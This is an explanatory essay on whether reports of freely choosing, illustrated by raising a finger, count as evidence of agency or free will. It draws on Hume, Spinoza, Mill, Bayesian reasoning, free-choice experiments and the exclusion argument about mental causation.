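# Are reports of free choice evidence of agency? The finger-raising case

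## The finger-raising case and what is being asked

An introspective report is a statement about one's own mind that the speaker offers as known from within, such as "my tooth hurts", "I was thinking about lunch" or "I chose to do that". Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Introspection*, defines introspection as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states, a way that people generally suppose is open to nobody else. In a report of free choice, which is one kind of introspective report, the speaker says that she acted and that what she did was up to her. Some philosophers have treated such reports as good evidence of free will, while some psychologists have argued that people construct them afterwards. The dispute is easiest to follow with a trivial action.

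### Raising a finger

Someone asks you to raise any finger, whenever you like. You wait a few seconds and raise your left index finger. They ask why you raised that one. You answer that you had no special reason, that you chose it freely, and that you could just as well have raised another.

A bystander offers a different account. You raised a finger because somebody asked you to, and you wouldn't have done so otherwise. The word "finger" ruled out a nod or a lifted foot, and may have brought the index finger to mind first, since people point with it. You used your left hand because you habitually alternate and used your right last time. You also wanted your choice to look free, a motive David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century. All of these factors were in place before the finger moved, and none of them is a free choice.

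The bystander's explanation is so far untested. The part about the word "finger" is a claim about priming, the effect of an earlier stimulus on a later response, often without the person noticing. Experimenters have to measure how strongly a word or a previous choice affects the next choice. The request and the wish to look free are reasons you might admit to if pressed, whereas the word and the habit would be causes without being your reasons.

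The example has no single author, but similar examples are well known. In section 621 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein considered a person raising an arm and asked what remains of the action once we take away the arm's upward movement. On a common but contested reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out, he wanted to know what an action has that a mere movement lacks, such as when my arm rises because someone tickles me in my sleep. Sandis (2015), in *Wittgenstein & ‘Friends’ on Action and the Will*, argued that this is a bad question and that Wittgenstein did not mean anyone to answer it. There need be no single inner element, an act of will, that turns a movement into an action. Wittgenstein remarked instead that voluntary movement "is marked by the absence of surprise". If he was right, people may sometimes say "I chose to" based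 on little more than the fact that the finger went up and they were not surprised.

### Agency, intention and the sense of agency

Agency is the capacity to act on one's own intentions, as opposed to merely moving or being moved. This is close to the standard conception of agents as beings that can act intentionally, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. Some philosophers reject this view and hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intent. Idle finger-raising seems to be the sort of action they have in mind.

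Agency may also come in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) divides it into seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny a sponge larva or a robotic vacuum cleaner a modest claim to agency. Neither can report its choices, so on this view agency does not require the ability to report it. This leaves open how much a report adds when there is one.

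An intention is a state that represents an action or goal, commits its holder to it and guides behaviour towards it. The commitment sets it apart from a desire. A person can want clean teeth, believe that a dentist would clean them, and still never go, whereas someone who intends to go has settled on going. Intentions need not come before the act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out, I can wave my arm intentionally without planning to, and in that case the intention is present in the waving itself.

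The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling an action. Agency itself is a capacity, so a person could in principle have one without the other. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides the experience into levels: feeling that one made the decision, controlled the movement, or brought about the result. Most experiments have concerned the result. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* describes another division, between the immediate feeling of control during a movement and the explicit judgment afterwards that one was the agent. Beliefs and context influence this judgment, as do bodily signals. "I chose to, freely" is a judgment of this kind, so it could be wrong even if the feeling during the movement was accurate.

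### Picking a finger

Psychologists have made a standard task out of scenes like this one. They call a selection among options a free choice when the instructions do not say which to take, and the phrase implies nothing about free will. In *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation*, Guseva, Bogler and colleagues (2023) had 388 people online make 1,000 choices each between two options, with one second for each choice. They told one group, "There is no right or wrong answer, we want you to decide spontaneously." Other groups had to choose randomly, irregularly, or as an imagined coin would fall, and another group guessed which of two coins was darker. The sequences were most random when people tried to be irregular or imagined the coin. So the bystander has a point about the request, because its wording can affect even the choices it leaves open.

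Researchers disagree about whether choices in such tasks are free even in the everyday sense. Guseva and colleagues note that experimenters often tell people to avoid patterns and to use the options equally often, which makes it doubtful that the choices feel free. According to *Are freely chosen actions generated by stimulus codes or effect codes?*, some researchers think free-choice tasks are essentially exercises in producing random sequences.

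*There Is No Free Won't* distinguishes decisions about what to do, when to do it, and whether to do it at all. The request to raise "any finger, whenever you like" lets you decide which of ten fingers to raise and when. Whether to raise one at all is nearly settled, because you had already agreed to take part, though you could have refused.

Deciding which finger to raise is an example of what the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called picking. They used "picking" for selecting when nothing favours one option over another, and "choosing" for selecting for a reason. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, thinks that picking pervades ordinary life, from the grocery store to the voting booth. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, produced both in the laboratory. Eighteen people first rated a range of charities and then saw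 them in pairs. In some blocks they pressed a key to decide which charity of the pair should get $1,000. In others each charity got $500 whichever key they pressed. People took 2.3 seconds on average when the press mattered and one second when it did not. Their decisions agreed with their earlier ratings 91% of the time when the press mattered and 52% of the time, about chance, when it did not.

The choice of the left index finger belongs with the 52%. Your standing preferences do not explain it, so habit, a stray word or noise in the nervous system might. This also limits what we can learn from the case, because people could be poor judges of how they pick a finger and still be good judges of why they gave to one charity and not the other.

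### Four claims in one sentence

"I freely chose to raise this finger" can assert several things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched:

- authorship: I did it;
- reason: I did it for this reason;
- timing: I decided to do it before the movement began;
- alternatives: I could have done otherwise.

Authorship requires more than a movement that begins in your own head. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His own desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. In the finger case, to claim authorship is to claim that you raised the finger, rather than that a twitch or an attack of nerves moved it.

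The reason claim is about which reason actually moved the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Davidson's point with a man who wants both a haircut and the cream soda sold at the barber's, but who goes only because of the haircut. Both desires would make sense of the trip, so neither he nor anyone else can tell from that alone which one moved him. He may then confabulate, which means giving a sincere but made-up account of why one acted or what one chose. According to the summary by Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people who explain their own responses often rely on an implicit common-sense theory and not on introspection. If you had said "I wanted to give my left hand a turn", that might have been true, or it might have been the explanation that any sensible person would guess.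 "I simply chose to" is less open to this doubt, because it names no reason. As Elizabeth Anscombe observed, one can act intentionally for no particular reason, so authorship can hold without a reason claim.

The report can be wrong about timing in the same way. If you raised your finger the way one waves an arm, with no decision beforehand, you still did it intentionally, but "I decided and then it moved" is false. According to a post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, the experience of lifting an index finger is typically that it just goes up, and people may come to separate the intending from the act when they stop to think about it. The report may therefore put the decision first partly because the person was asked for an explanation.

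The alternatives claim is the most ambiguous of the four. In a recent internet forum post, someone described raising their right hand and then wondering whether it could have stayed down if the universe had run again from thirty seconds earlier, with every atom in the same place and every random event the same. The person felt strongly that it could, but was not sure the feeling was right. Libertarian free will (which is unrelated to the political movement) requires this kind of freedom, in which earlier events do not settle the choice. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if earlier events fully cause every action. *Thou Art Physics* describes it as the position that one can define free will satisfyingly in a way that fits deterministic physics. A compatibilist can read "I could have raised my thumb" as meaning that you would have raised it if you had wanted to, and that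 nothing was holding it down. This is easy to believe of a healthy hand, but it is a much weaker claim than the one about rerunning the universe, even though people use the same words for both.

### When a report counts as evidence

A report supports a claim to the extent that people are more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

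The prior odds compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false, before anyone has spoken. The posterior odds compare the same chances after the report. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The report supports the claim if this ratio is well above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is almost no evidence if the ratio is near 1, however sincere the speaker is.

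Suppose an experimenter has a device that can lift a person's finger so smoothly that nobody can feel it working. She tests 100 people. The device lifts the finger for 50 of them, and the other 50 lift it themselves, so the prior odds that a randomly chosen person lifted their own finger are 1 to 1. Afterwards all 100 say "I chose to raise it". The probability of this report is 1 whether or not the person lifted their own finger, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds remain 1 to 1. Although 50 of the reports are true, the experimenter can't use them to tell who lifted their own finger.

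Now suppose that 10 of the 50 people whose finger the device lifted say "it moved by itself", while everything else stays the same. The ratio for "I chose to" becomes 1/0.8, or 1.25, which raises the probability of authorship from 50% to about 56%, so that report is still poor evidence. But "it moved by itself" is now decisive evidence that the device lifted the finger, because nobody who raised their own finger says so. If only 5 of the 50 wrongly said "I chose to", the ratio for that report would be 10 and the probability of authorship would rise to about 91%.

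The ratio depends on which claim is being tested and how that claim might be false. The same sentence could be strong evidence of authorship but no evidence about timing. People might also reliably distinguish their own movements from those caused by someone pulling on the finger, yet fail to distinguish them from those caused by the imaginary device. Outside the laboratory, such devices are rare and the prior odds of authorship are enormous. When you say that you raised your finger, you are almost certainly right, and this would be true even if your saying so added no evidence.

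### Causes and tracking

The bystander's challenge asks both whether earlier causes explain the choice and whether the report is evidence about how the choice was made. These questions are easy to confuse. The report is evidence if its likelihood ratio differs from 1 for any of the four claims.

The answer to the question about causes does not settle the question about tracking. A thermometer's reading is fully caused, and it is informative because the temperature is among its causes. Similarly, if the process that led you to choose your left index finger also produced your report of the choice, the report could be both fully caused and accurate. Conversely, even if no earlier event settled your choice, you might have given the same report however the choice came about. The psychologist Daniel Wegner addressed the question about tracking when he held that the feeling of will indicates that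 we think we caused an act and does not reveal how the act came about. The exclusion argument, on which a complete physical explanation leaves no causal role for a person's reasons, addresses the question about causes, and its strength does not depend on whether anyone ever reports a choice.

The two questions also call for different experiments. An experimenter who can predict from your last ten choices that you will raise your left index finger has learned something about what causes the eleventh. To learn about the report, she would have to find cases where one of the four claims is false and see whether people still give the same report.

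## What introspection can show about freedom

The alternatives claim is the hardest to check of the four claims in "I freely chose to raise this finger", because no experimenter can repeat the choice under identical conditions to find out whether you could have raised your thumb. The main evidence for the claim has therefore been introspection, and philosophers have argued for centuries about whether introspection can provide such evidence. Their dispute is about the strict reading of the claim, which is that you could have chosen differently even if everything before the choice had been exactly the same.

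### Feeling free and being free

The philosopher Ledger Wood, quoted in Caruso's *Consciousness and Free Will*, stated the argument in its simplest form: "I feel myself free, therefore, I am free." René Descartes thought that nothing is more evident to us than our own freedom, and Ota (2020), in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, cites his passage as one of many like it. C. A. Campbell, a twentieth-century libertarian, asked everyone to try the introspective experiment. He could not help believing that it lay with him, "quite absolutely", which of two open possibilities he adopted (quoted in Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2004, *The Phenomenology of Free Will*).

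Caruso objects that the argument needs an extra premise. You look inward and find nothing that settles your choice. To conclude that nothing did settle it, you must also assume that you would have noticed if something had. He thinks this assumption is false, because people are often unaware of what causes their actions. He cites hypnotised subjects who crawl on the floor because a hypnotist told them to, but say they are looking for a lost earring.

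Baruch Spinoza attacked the same assumption in 1674, in a letter to his friend G. H. Schuller. Schuller had passed on an objection from the mathematician Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who said he was conscious that he could wish to write or not to write. Spinoza asked him to imagine a moving stone that becomes able to think. The stone knows that it is striving to keep moving, but knows nothing of the push that set it going. It will believe that it is free and that it keeps moving only because it wants to. Spinoza wrote that human freedom consists only in people being conscious of their desires and ignorant of what causes them. A baby thinks it freely wants milk, and a drunk man thinks he freely says things he will regret when sober.

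Spinoza's stone is a poor model of a person in one respect, because it would keep moving whatever it wanted, whereas you would probably have kept your hand still if you had not wanted to raise a finger. But his diagnosis doesn't depend on this. If people cannot feel the causes of their desires, they will feel none whether or not any exist, so not feeling them is almost no evidence that they don't exist.

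### Hume's second trial

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume agreed that people who look inward feel no necessary connection between their motives and their actions. They infer that the will works differently from matter. Hume thought this inference was mistaken, because nobody perceives a necessary connection between physical events either. We see only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another, and he thought actions follow motives about as regularly.

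Hume wrote in a footnote that people are so sure of their freedom because of "a false sensation or seeming experience". On his view, to call an action necessary is to say that someone who considers it will infer it from what came before. Liberty, as opposed to necessity, is only the lack of that inference, which we feel as a certain looseness. A spectator who knows your character and motives seldom feels this looseness when thinking about what you will do, but you often feel it while acting and mistake it for a perception that nothing determines your will.

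Hume then described what happens when somebody challenges the feeling. Suppose you have raised your left index finger and a friend denies that you could have raised the right one. You can imagine willing it, and you feel something like a faint beginning of the movement. You are sure that this could have become a real movement, and you raise your right finger to prove it. But you overlook your new motive, the desire to show that you are free.

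The second trial therefore took place under different conditions from the first. You have shown that you can raise your right finger after somebody denies that you can, but not that you could have raised it a moment earlier, before the denial. Further trials won't help, since you start each one remembering the last. The demonstration is still good evidence for the weaker claim that your right finger moves when you want it to. Hume thought that this was all anyone could reasonably mean by liberty, and that everyone who is not in chains has it.

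In the 1830s the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences offered a prize for an essay on whether free will can be proved from self-consciousness. Arthur Schopenhauer won the prize in 1839 by arguing that it can't. He argued that a person can tell from self-consciousness that he can do what he wills, but not whether he could have willed anything else. Schopenhauer imagined a man who finishes work at six in the evening and reflects that he could go for a walk, visit the theatre, or run out of the city gate and never return. Instead he goes home to his wife, and thinks he does this of his own free will too. Schopenhauer compared him to water in a pond reflecting that it could rise in waves or rush downhill, when it can do so only in a storm or on a slope.

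If you are asked whether you could have willed to raise your thumb, the tempting answer, "Yes, if I had wanted to," does not settle the question, because it leaves open whether you could have wanted to.

### Whether anyone can be conscious of an ability

John Stuart Mill made a more general objection in his 1865 book on the Scottish philosopher Sir William Hamilton, who had appealed to consciousness as evidence of free will. Mill argued that we can be conscious of what we do and feel but not of what we are able to do, because an ability concerns what would happen and we are conscious only of what is happening. We learn what we can do by having done it, or something similar.

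Mill's example was the choice of whether to commit murder. A murderer is supposed to be conscious that he could have abstained. Mill asked whether he is conscious that he could have abstained even if the temptation had been stronger than his aversion to the crime and his fear of the consequences. Mill thought not. When we imagine having acted otherwise, he wrote, we always imagine that something beforehand was different, such as what we knew or how much we wanted something. In *A System of Logic*, he also observed that we don't feel less free when our close friends know what we will do, and that we may even resent it if they doubt what we will do.

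The Philosopher's *Personhood and Freewill* (2004) gives a reason to doubt his claim that nobody can be conscious of an ability. Many people with amnesia have forgotten their past but still know what they can do. A runner who loses his memory after a blow to the head may still know that he can run ten kilometres. People do misjudge their abilities, but they also misjudge what they see, and that is no reason to distrust eyesight altogether.

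The runner is a good counterexample to the idea that we must remember doing something to know that we can do it. He is a weaker counterexample to Mill, because his knowledge may still come from the years of running he has forgotten. His knowledge is also of a general ability. He can know that he is able to run ten kilometres without knowing whether, on an evening when he stayed in his chair, he could have got up and run even if all his thoughts and desires had been the same.

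Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, had already defended the belief in freedom in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), while accepting that we are conscious only of exercising a power and never of the power itself. He held that everyone has a natural conviction of acting freely, which appears too early and too universally to come from reasoning. People rely on it whenever they deliberate or make a promise, because it makes no sense to deliberate about something you think is out of your power. Reid thought we should trust this conviction until somebody shows it to be false, just as we trust our senses and memory. He saw no reason to be more suspicious of one natural faculty than of the others.

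In *Can we know that we have free will by introspection?* (1960), Keith Lehrer argued that introspection can support the belief in free will. He reported finding in himself the kind of experience Campbell had described, and could not believe that other people lacked it. An objector has to show that people would be about as likely to feel free whether or not they were free (a likelihood ratio near 1), not just that a person could feel free without being free.

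### What the experience of choosing contains

Whether the experience of free choice is accurate depends on what it is an experience of. Adolf Grünbaum, whom Nahmias and colleagues contrast with Campbell and Lehrer, looked for the feeling that he could have acted otherwise. He found only that he had been able to act on his strongest desire and could have acted differently if another motive had prevailed. This experience would be accurate even if earlier events determine everything.

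Honma and Inarimori (2025), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, separate the sense that I can do otherwise from the sense that I myself bring the action about. The philosopher Terence Horgan has focused on the second. He holds that when you raise a finger, you experience yourself as moving it, rather than experiencing it as happening to move just as you wanted or as moved by your desires. He and his colleagues do not conclude that a self beyond a person's mental states really is the cause. David Rosenthal, whom Ota quotes, describes the experience differently. He says that our acts of will seem to cause our movements and typically seem to have no cause themselves.

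Failing to experience a cause of one's choice is different from experiencing the choice as uncaused. In the same way, someone who looks into a dark room and sees no cat has not seen that there is no cat. If people only fail to experience a cause when they choose, a person who learns that earlier events caused her choice has learned something new, but her experience was not an illusion. Campbell's argument needs people to experience their choices as uncaused, and it is hard to tell by introspection which of the two experiences they have.

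Some philosophers doubt that there is any special experience of acting. Mylopoulos (2022), in *The Proprietary Nature of Agentive Experience*, discusses Jesse Prinz's view that we feel something distinctive only when something else controls us. Horgan replies to such doubts with a thought experiment about a woman's duplicate, who has the same body, brain organisation and sensations but never experiences her movements as coming from herself. He argues that if we can imagine this duplicate in as much detail as we like, ordinary people must have an experience that she lacks.

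Mylopoulos agrees with Horgan that the experience of acting exists, but she rejects this argument for it. Horgan asks us to imagine that the duplicate's movements feel to the duplicate like a knee-jerk reflex. This adds a feeling of being moved but need not remove any feeling of acting, so someone who thinks there is no feeling of acting could imagine it too. Mylopoulos relies instead on how complicated actions are. She finds it implausible that someone flipping an omelette or threading a needle can feel a loss of control but never feel in control.

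She defines an experience of agency as one that typically accompanies action and is typically absent otherwise. If people have such an experience and base their reports on it, "I raised it" is good evidence of authorship. But the report would not yet show whether they could have raised another finger instead.

### Asking people who are not philosophers

Philosophers may find in themselves what their theories lead them to expect. Nahmias and colleagues therefore surveyed 96 undergraduates who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined having made a tough decision and thinking "I could have chosen otherwise", then picked the statement that best described what they meant. Sixty-two percent meant that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or what came to mind. Another 35% meant that they could have done so with everything exactly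 the same, and 3% chose neither description.

The same authors recovered a forgotten 1927 experiment by the psychologist Honoria Wells. Six trained observers, including Wells, learned the tastes of eight liquids and then chose between two at a time over hundreds of trials, describing each choice immediately. Their descriptions were mostly passive. One observer wrote that a liquid "seemed to draw me". When two liquids were almost equally good or bad, the observers tended to feel less in control, and one reported "a great feeling of impotence". They also said that something was missing from their descriptions, and were told to attend closely to it in later trials. They soon reported experiences of "Self-activity", a term they knew from the literature. They may have learned to notice something that was there all along, or they may equally have learned to describe their choices as the theory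 required, and we cannot tell which from their reports.

In 2013 Oisín Deery and colleagues got a result that seems to contradict the student survey. As Honma and Inarimori recount, participants chose between two charities, either in imagination or with real money at stake, and rated on a seven-point scale how far it felt as if they could choose either. Those who agreed that it felt this way then read an explanation of "causal completeness", the idea that earlier events fully cause everything that happens, and had to answer two questions about it correctly. They then rated how far they agreed that, if causal completeness is true, they couldn't really have chosen differently. On a scale where 7 meant complete agreement, the average was 5.60 among the 35 people who had imagined the choice and 5.78 among the 37 who had made it.

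Another of their experiments comes closer to raising a finger. Participants pressed one of two buttons, knowing that one would pay five cents but not which. Nothing favoured either button, so this was picking. The 41 people asked about their ability to choose tended, as before, to think it incompatible with causal completeness (average 5.34). Another 38, asked about their uncertainty, tended to deny that causal completeness would mean they had known which button paid (average 2.66). This suggests that the feeling of having open options is more than a feeling of not knowing something. But these people were uncertain about which button would pay, so the experiment did not test whether the feeling comes from not knowing which button one is about to press.

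Honma and Inarimori have other reservations. The participants recalled their experience just after reading about determinism, which may have coloured the memory, and some may have passed the true-or-false test by guessing. They also cite Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, who suggest that people often misunderstand determinism. Some take it to mean that their beliefs and desires have no effect on what they do. Anyone who understood causal completeness that way would agree that they couldn't really have chosen differently.

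A further difficulty with both sets of results is that people have to work out whether an experience is compatible with determinism, so their answers reflect reasoning as well as experience. The Nahmias survey also asked about tough decisions, while Deery's button choices involved no reasons, so people may simply experience the two kinds of choice differently. The studies do show that "I could have chosen otherwise" doesn't mean the same thing to everyone, so a listener can't tell from the words alone whether the speaker is making the strict claim.

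### Why a decider might feel free in either case

The physicist Seth Lloyd argued in "A Turing test for free will" (2012) that even a fully deterministic decider would find its own choices unpredictable. He adapted Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In a simplified version of the argument, suppose that some program could predict what any decider will choose, in fewer steps than the decider needs to choose it. A decider that must raise its left or right hand could then run this program on a description of itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. If the program predicts "left", the decider raises its right hand. The prediction is wrong, so no such program can exist.

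In general, a decider has no quicker way to find out what it will decide than to go through the decision. Lloyd based a test on this, in which a decider asks itself whether it makes decisions, whether it reasons about them, whether it can model its own behaviour and that of others, and whether it can predict its own decisions in advance. A decider that answers yes to all but the last question is likely to believe that it has free will, but its answers do not show that the belief is true.

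The theorem rules out a shortcut that works for every decider and every decision, but particular decisions can still be easy to predict. You know, for example, that you won't put your hand in a fire. An observer with a faster computer could also predict the contrary decider, if the prediction stays hidden from it. Lloyd has shown that uncertainty about one's own choices is normal for a reasoning system and doesn't require a gap in the causes. He has not proved that you are unable to predict which finger you will raise.

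But being uncertain about something is different from feeling that it is open. I may not know what is in a locked box and still be sure that its contents are fixed. In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, offers an explanation of how we get from uncertainty to a feeling of openness. He starts from the idea that the brain's cortex constantly learns models to predict what will happen next. It soon predicts a rock in the hand almost perfectly. It can't predict the static on a television, but the static doesn't matter, so we stop attending to it. A live mouse holds our attention and keeps surprising us. Byrnes thinks that the cortex models things like the mouse as inherently unpredictable, much as we treat a joke as funny in itself. If their unpredictable actions also tend towards some result, we see them as wanting it.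 For example, I can't predict exactly how a man will move his arm as he reaches for his coffee, but I can predict that he will drink it.

According to Byrnes, a child who has learned this pattern from people and animals applies it to her own mind. An appealing thought sets off planning, and she can't predict what plan she will come up with, though it will probably serve the thought that started it. She comes to model a source of unpredictable wanting inside herself, which Byrnes calls the Active Self, and attributes her deliberate actions to it. This would explain why people resist the idea that a mechanism produces their decisions. When a complicated clock surprises them, they assume it's because they don't know how it works, but they model the Active Self as unpredictable by nature, so a mechanism underneath it seems as impossible as a square circle.

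Byrnes's account is a hypothesis that he has not tested experimentally. It fits Wells's observers less well than it fits Campbell, since they often described their choices as happening to them. Byrnes allows for some of this variation, because he claims only to describe the most common way people in his culture model themselves.

### Evidence of a decision

If Lloyd and Byrnes are roughly right, people would report that they could have chosen otherwise whether or not earlier events settled the choice. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, so the report would be almost no evidence that the choice was uncaused. But this lack of evidence would not show that the choice had a sufficient cause.

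Reid could reply that the belief in trees also has a causal explanation, and nobody stops believing in trees because of it. But that explanation includes trees, just as the explanation of a thermometer's reading includes the temperature. Neither Lloyd's nor Byrnes's account requires an undetermined choice. To use the report as evidence again, a libertarian would have to say what people would notice if their choices were determined, and why they would then report something different.

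On the same accounts, the report is stronger evidence that a decision took place. Byrnes thinks people attribute deliberate actions, but usually not reflexes, to the Active Self. Byrnes also argues that if the laws of physics determine what a person does, they do so through her thinking it over and deciding.

The report "I chose to" could be good evidence that someone made a decision without being evidence that the decision was uncaused. In an invented example, 95% of people who make a decision later say "I chose to", as do 5% of people who move by reflex. The report is then 19 times as likely after a decision as after a reflex. But suppose 95% of people say it whether earlier events settled their decision or, if there are any such cases, left it open. The report is then equally likely in both groups, so it isn't evidence that a decision was open.

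Whether the real figure for decisions is anywhere near 19 depends on how often people say "I chose to" when they decided nothing. Daniel Wegner, who held that we infer our authorship from our thoughts and actions, would expect this to happen fairly often in the right circumstances. Also, in the finger case, your report may be good evidence that you decided to do as you were asked, but picking the left index finger may have involved hardly any further decision.

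## Whether a full causal explanation leaves room for agency

Suppose that the bystander's explanation of your raised finger is complete, and a scientist has traced every cause, from the request and your habit of alternating hands down to the firing of single neurons. One could conclude that your brain raised the finger and you did not. *My brain made me do it* (List and Menzies, 2017) quotes the neuroscientist Sam Harris, who wrote that his choice of coffee over tea "was made for me by events in my brain". Whether that conclusion follows depends on what causes a movement must have to count as something you did.

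### Actions and their causes

According to the causal theory of action, a movement is an intentional action if suitable beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. You want to do what the experimenter asked, you believe that raising any finger will do, you form an intention to raise one, and this intention causes the finger to go up. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons can be causes. Lepore and Ludwig recount that most philosophers then disagreed, when Wittgenstein's influence was still strong. Davidson's argument, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, was that a person may have many reasons for doing something but act on only one of them. If a man has two reasons for going to the barber's, a haircut and a cream soda, but only the desire for a haircut causes him to go, then on Davidson's view the haircut is the reason he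 went.

If Davidson was right, causes as such don't threaten agency, because your finger's rising is your action only if something in your mind caused it.

The theory needs the words "in the right way" because of cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the man he is holding on a rope. That wish would be a reason to let go, but it unnerves him and so causes his grip to loosen. *On deviant causal chains* quotes Davidson's remark that it might be that "he never chose to loosen his hold". Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Similarly, you might intend to raise your left index finger in ten seconds, but the thought of performing for an experimenter makes you so nervous that the finger jerks up. If you then said "I meant to raise it", you would be right about the intention but wrong to imply that you had carried it out.

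Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, says the problem arises partly because the mental cause in such cases only starts the movement and doesn't control it afterward. Most defenders of the causal theory now require the intention to guide and sustain the movement as well. When you raise a finger deliberately, you stop at roughly the height you meant to reach and correct the movement if something gets in the way, whereas the climber's trembling follows no plan.

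Guidance does not deal with every case. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's movements match his intentions, but it is up to the neurophysiologist whether the man moves. Buckareff reports wide agreement that the man is not acting intentionally, because the causal chain runs through another person's decision.

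### The exclusion argument

On the causal theory, your intention has to do some causal work. When we imagine following the physiological process that ends with a hand going up, the philosopher Eric Marcus observes, it is hard to see what is left for the intention to do. Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument about mental states in general, and List and Menzies state a version of it about free will. In the finger case it goes as follows:

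1. You raised your finger freely only if your intention caused it to rise.
2. The physical state of your brain and body at the time of the intention was enough to make the finger rise.
3. Your intention was not identical to that physical state, although the physical state fixed what you intended.
4. If a physical state is enough to produce an event, nothing else at the same time also causes the event, unless it has two independent causes.

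It follows that your intention did not cause the finger to rise, so you did not raise it freely. The exception for independent causes, such as two assassins who happen to shoot the same person at once, doesn't apply here because your intention depends on your brain state.

The argument concerns a physical state at the time of the intention, and earlier causes are much less of a threat to the intention's causal role. When a row of dominoes falls, the push on the first domino is enough to bring down the last, but the middle dominoes still help cause its fall. Similarly, the experimenter's request may have caused your intention, which may then have caused the movement. Even if the bystander's list of earlier causes is complete, your intention may still be one of the causes of the movement.

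Rejecting the conclusion requires rejecting a premise. It would be odd to give up the claim that a free action needs a mental cause, since raising your finger could then be free even if nothing in your mind caused it. Some philosophers say that the agent herself, rather than any of her mental states, causes her free actions, but List and Menzies find this mysterious.

A dualist could deny that the physical state was enough to make the finger rise, and hold that a non-physical mind also acts on the brain. This conflicts with the usual scientific picture, in which physical events can be explained without non-physical causes. Appealing to chance is not much better, because List and Menzies show that a similar argument works even if your brain state only made it very likely that the finger would rise.

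Kim himself avoided the problem by denying that intentions are distinct from physical states. If your intention is a brain state, it causes whatever that state causes, so there is no separate cause to exclude. The usual objection is that the same intention can occur in different physical forms. You could intend to raise your left index finger on Monday and again on Tuesday without the same neurons firing in the same order. List and Menzies accept this objection and instead reject the premise that a sufficient physical state excludes other causes.

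### Changing the intention or the neurons

Their reason concerns what causes are. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, defends an interventionist account, on which one thing causes another if a suitable intervention on the first would change the second while other relevant factors stay fixed. He discussed the exclusion argument in these terms in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008).

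*Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, by List and Menzies, takes up Woodward's example from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech. Andersen and his colleagues recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for particular targets. A program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The signals were average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing can produce the same average, so one intention can correspond to many detailed patterns.

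Now apply this to the finger. Keep the request, the room and the condition of your hand as they were, and compare what would happen in three situations:

| Situation | Intention | Firing pattern | Left index finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | Raise it | A | Rises |
| Different neural detail | Raise it | B, another form of the same intention | Rises |
| Different intention | Keep still | C | Stays down |

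List and Menzies count something as a cause if the effect occurs when it is present and doesn't occur when it is absent. Your intention meets both conditions, so it made the difference to whether your finger rose. Pattern A was enough to raise the finger, but it fails the second condition, because without it you would probably have had the same intention in another form, and the finger would still have risen. List and Menzies compare this to a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson target because the target is red, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

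The results in the table are expected, not experimental, and could turn out to be wrong. If the finger rose only when pattern A occurred, and stayed down when you had the same intention in the form of pattern B, the neural detail would matter. List and Menzies accept this. Similarly, a pigeon that had learned to peck only at crimson would be pecking because the target was crimson. List and Menzies conclude that the question has to be settled separately for each system.

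Kim would not have accepted List and Menzies's test, because he thought a cause must produce its effect, not just make a difference to it. They reply that nobody has explained clearly what production adds. Production can't just mean that the cause guarantees the effect, because a man's taking a contraceptive pill guarantees that he won't become pregnant but doesn't cause it. They also point out that a controlled experiment measures whether one thing makes a difference to another. If that isn't enough to establish causation, most experimental evidence for causes in other sciences falls short too.

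A more technical objection uses the interventionists' own definitions. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) develop what they consider its strongest form in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*. A clean test of a drug must not also change the patients' diet, because the diet might cure them. Similarly, a clean intervention on your intention must not affect the finger by another route. But nobody can change your intention without also changing your firing pattern, which also causes the movement. In the table, the experimenter changed both. If a clean intervention on an intention is impossible, then by the interventionists' definitions intentions cause nothing.

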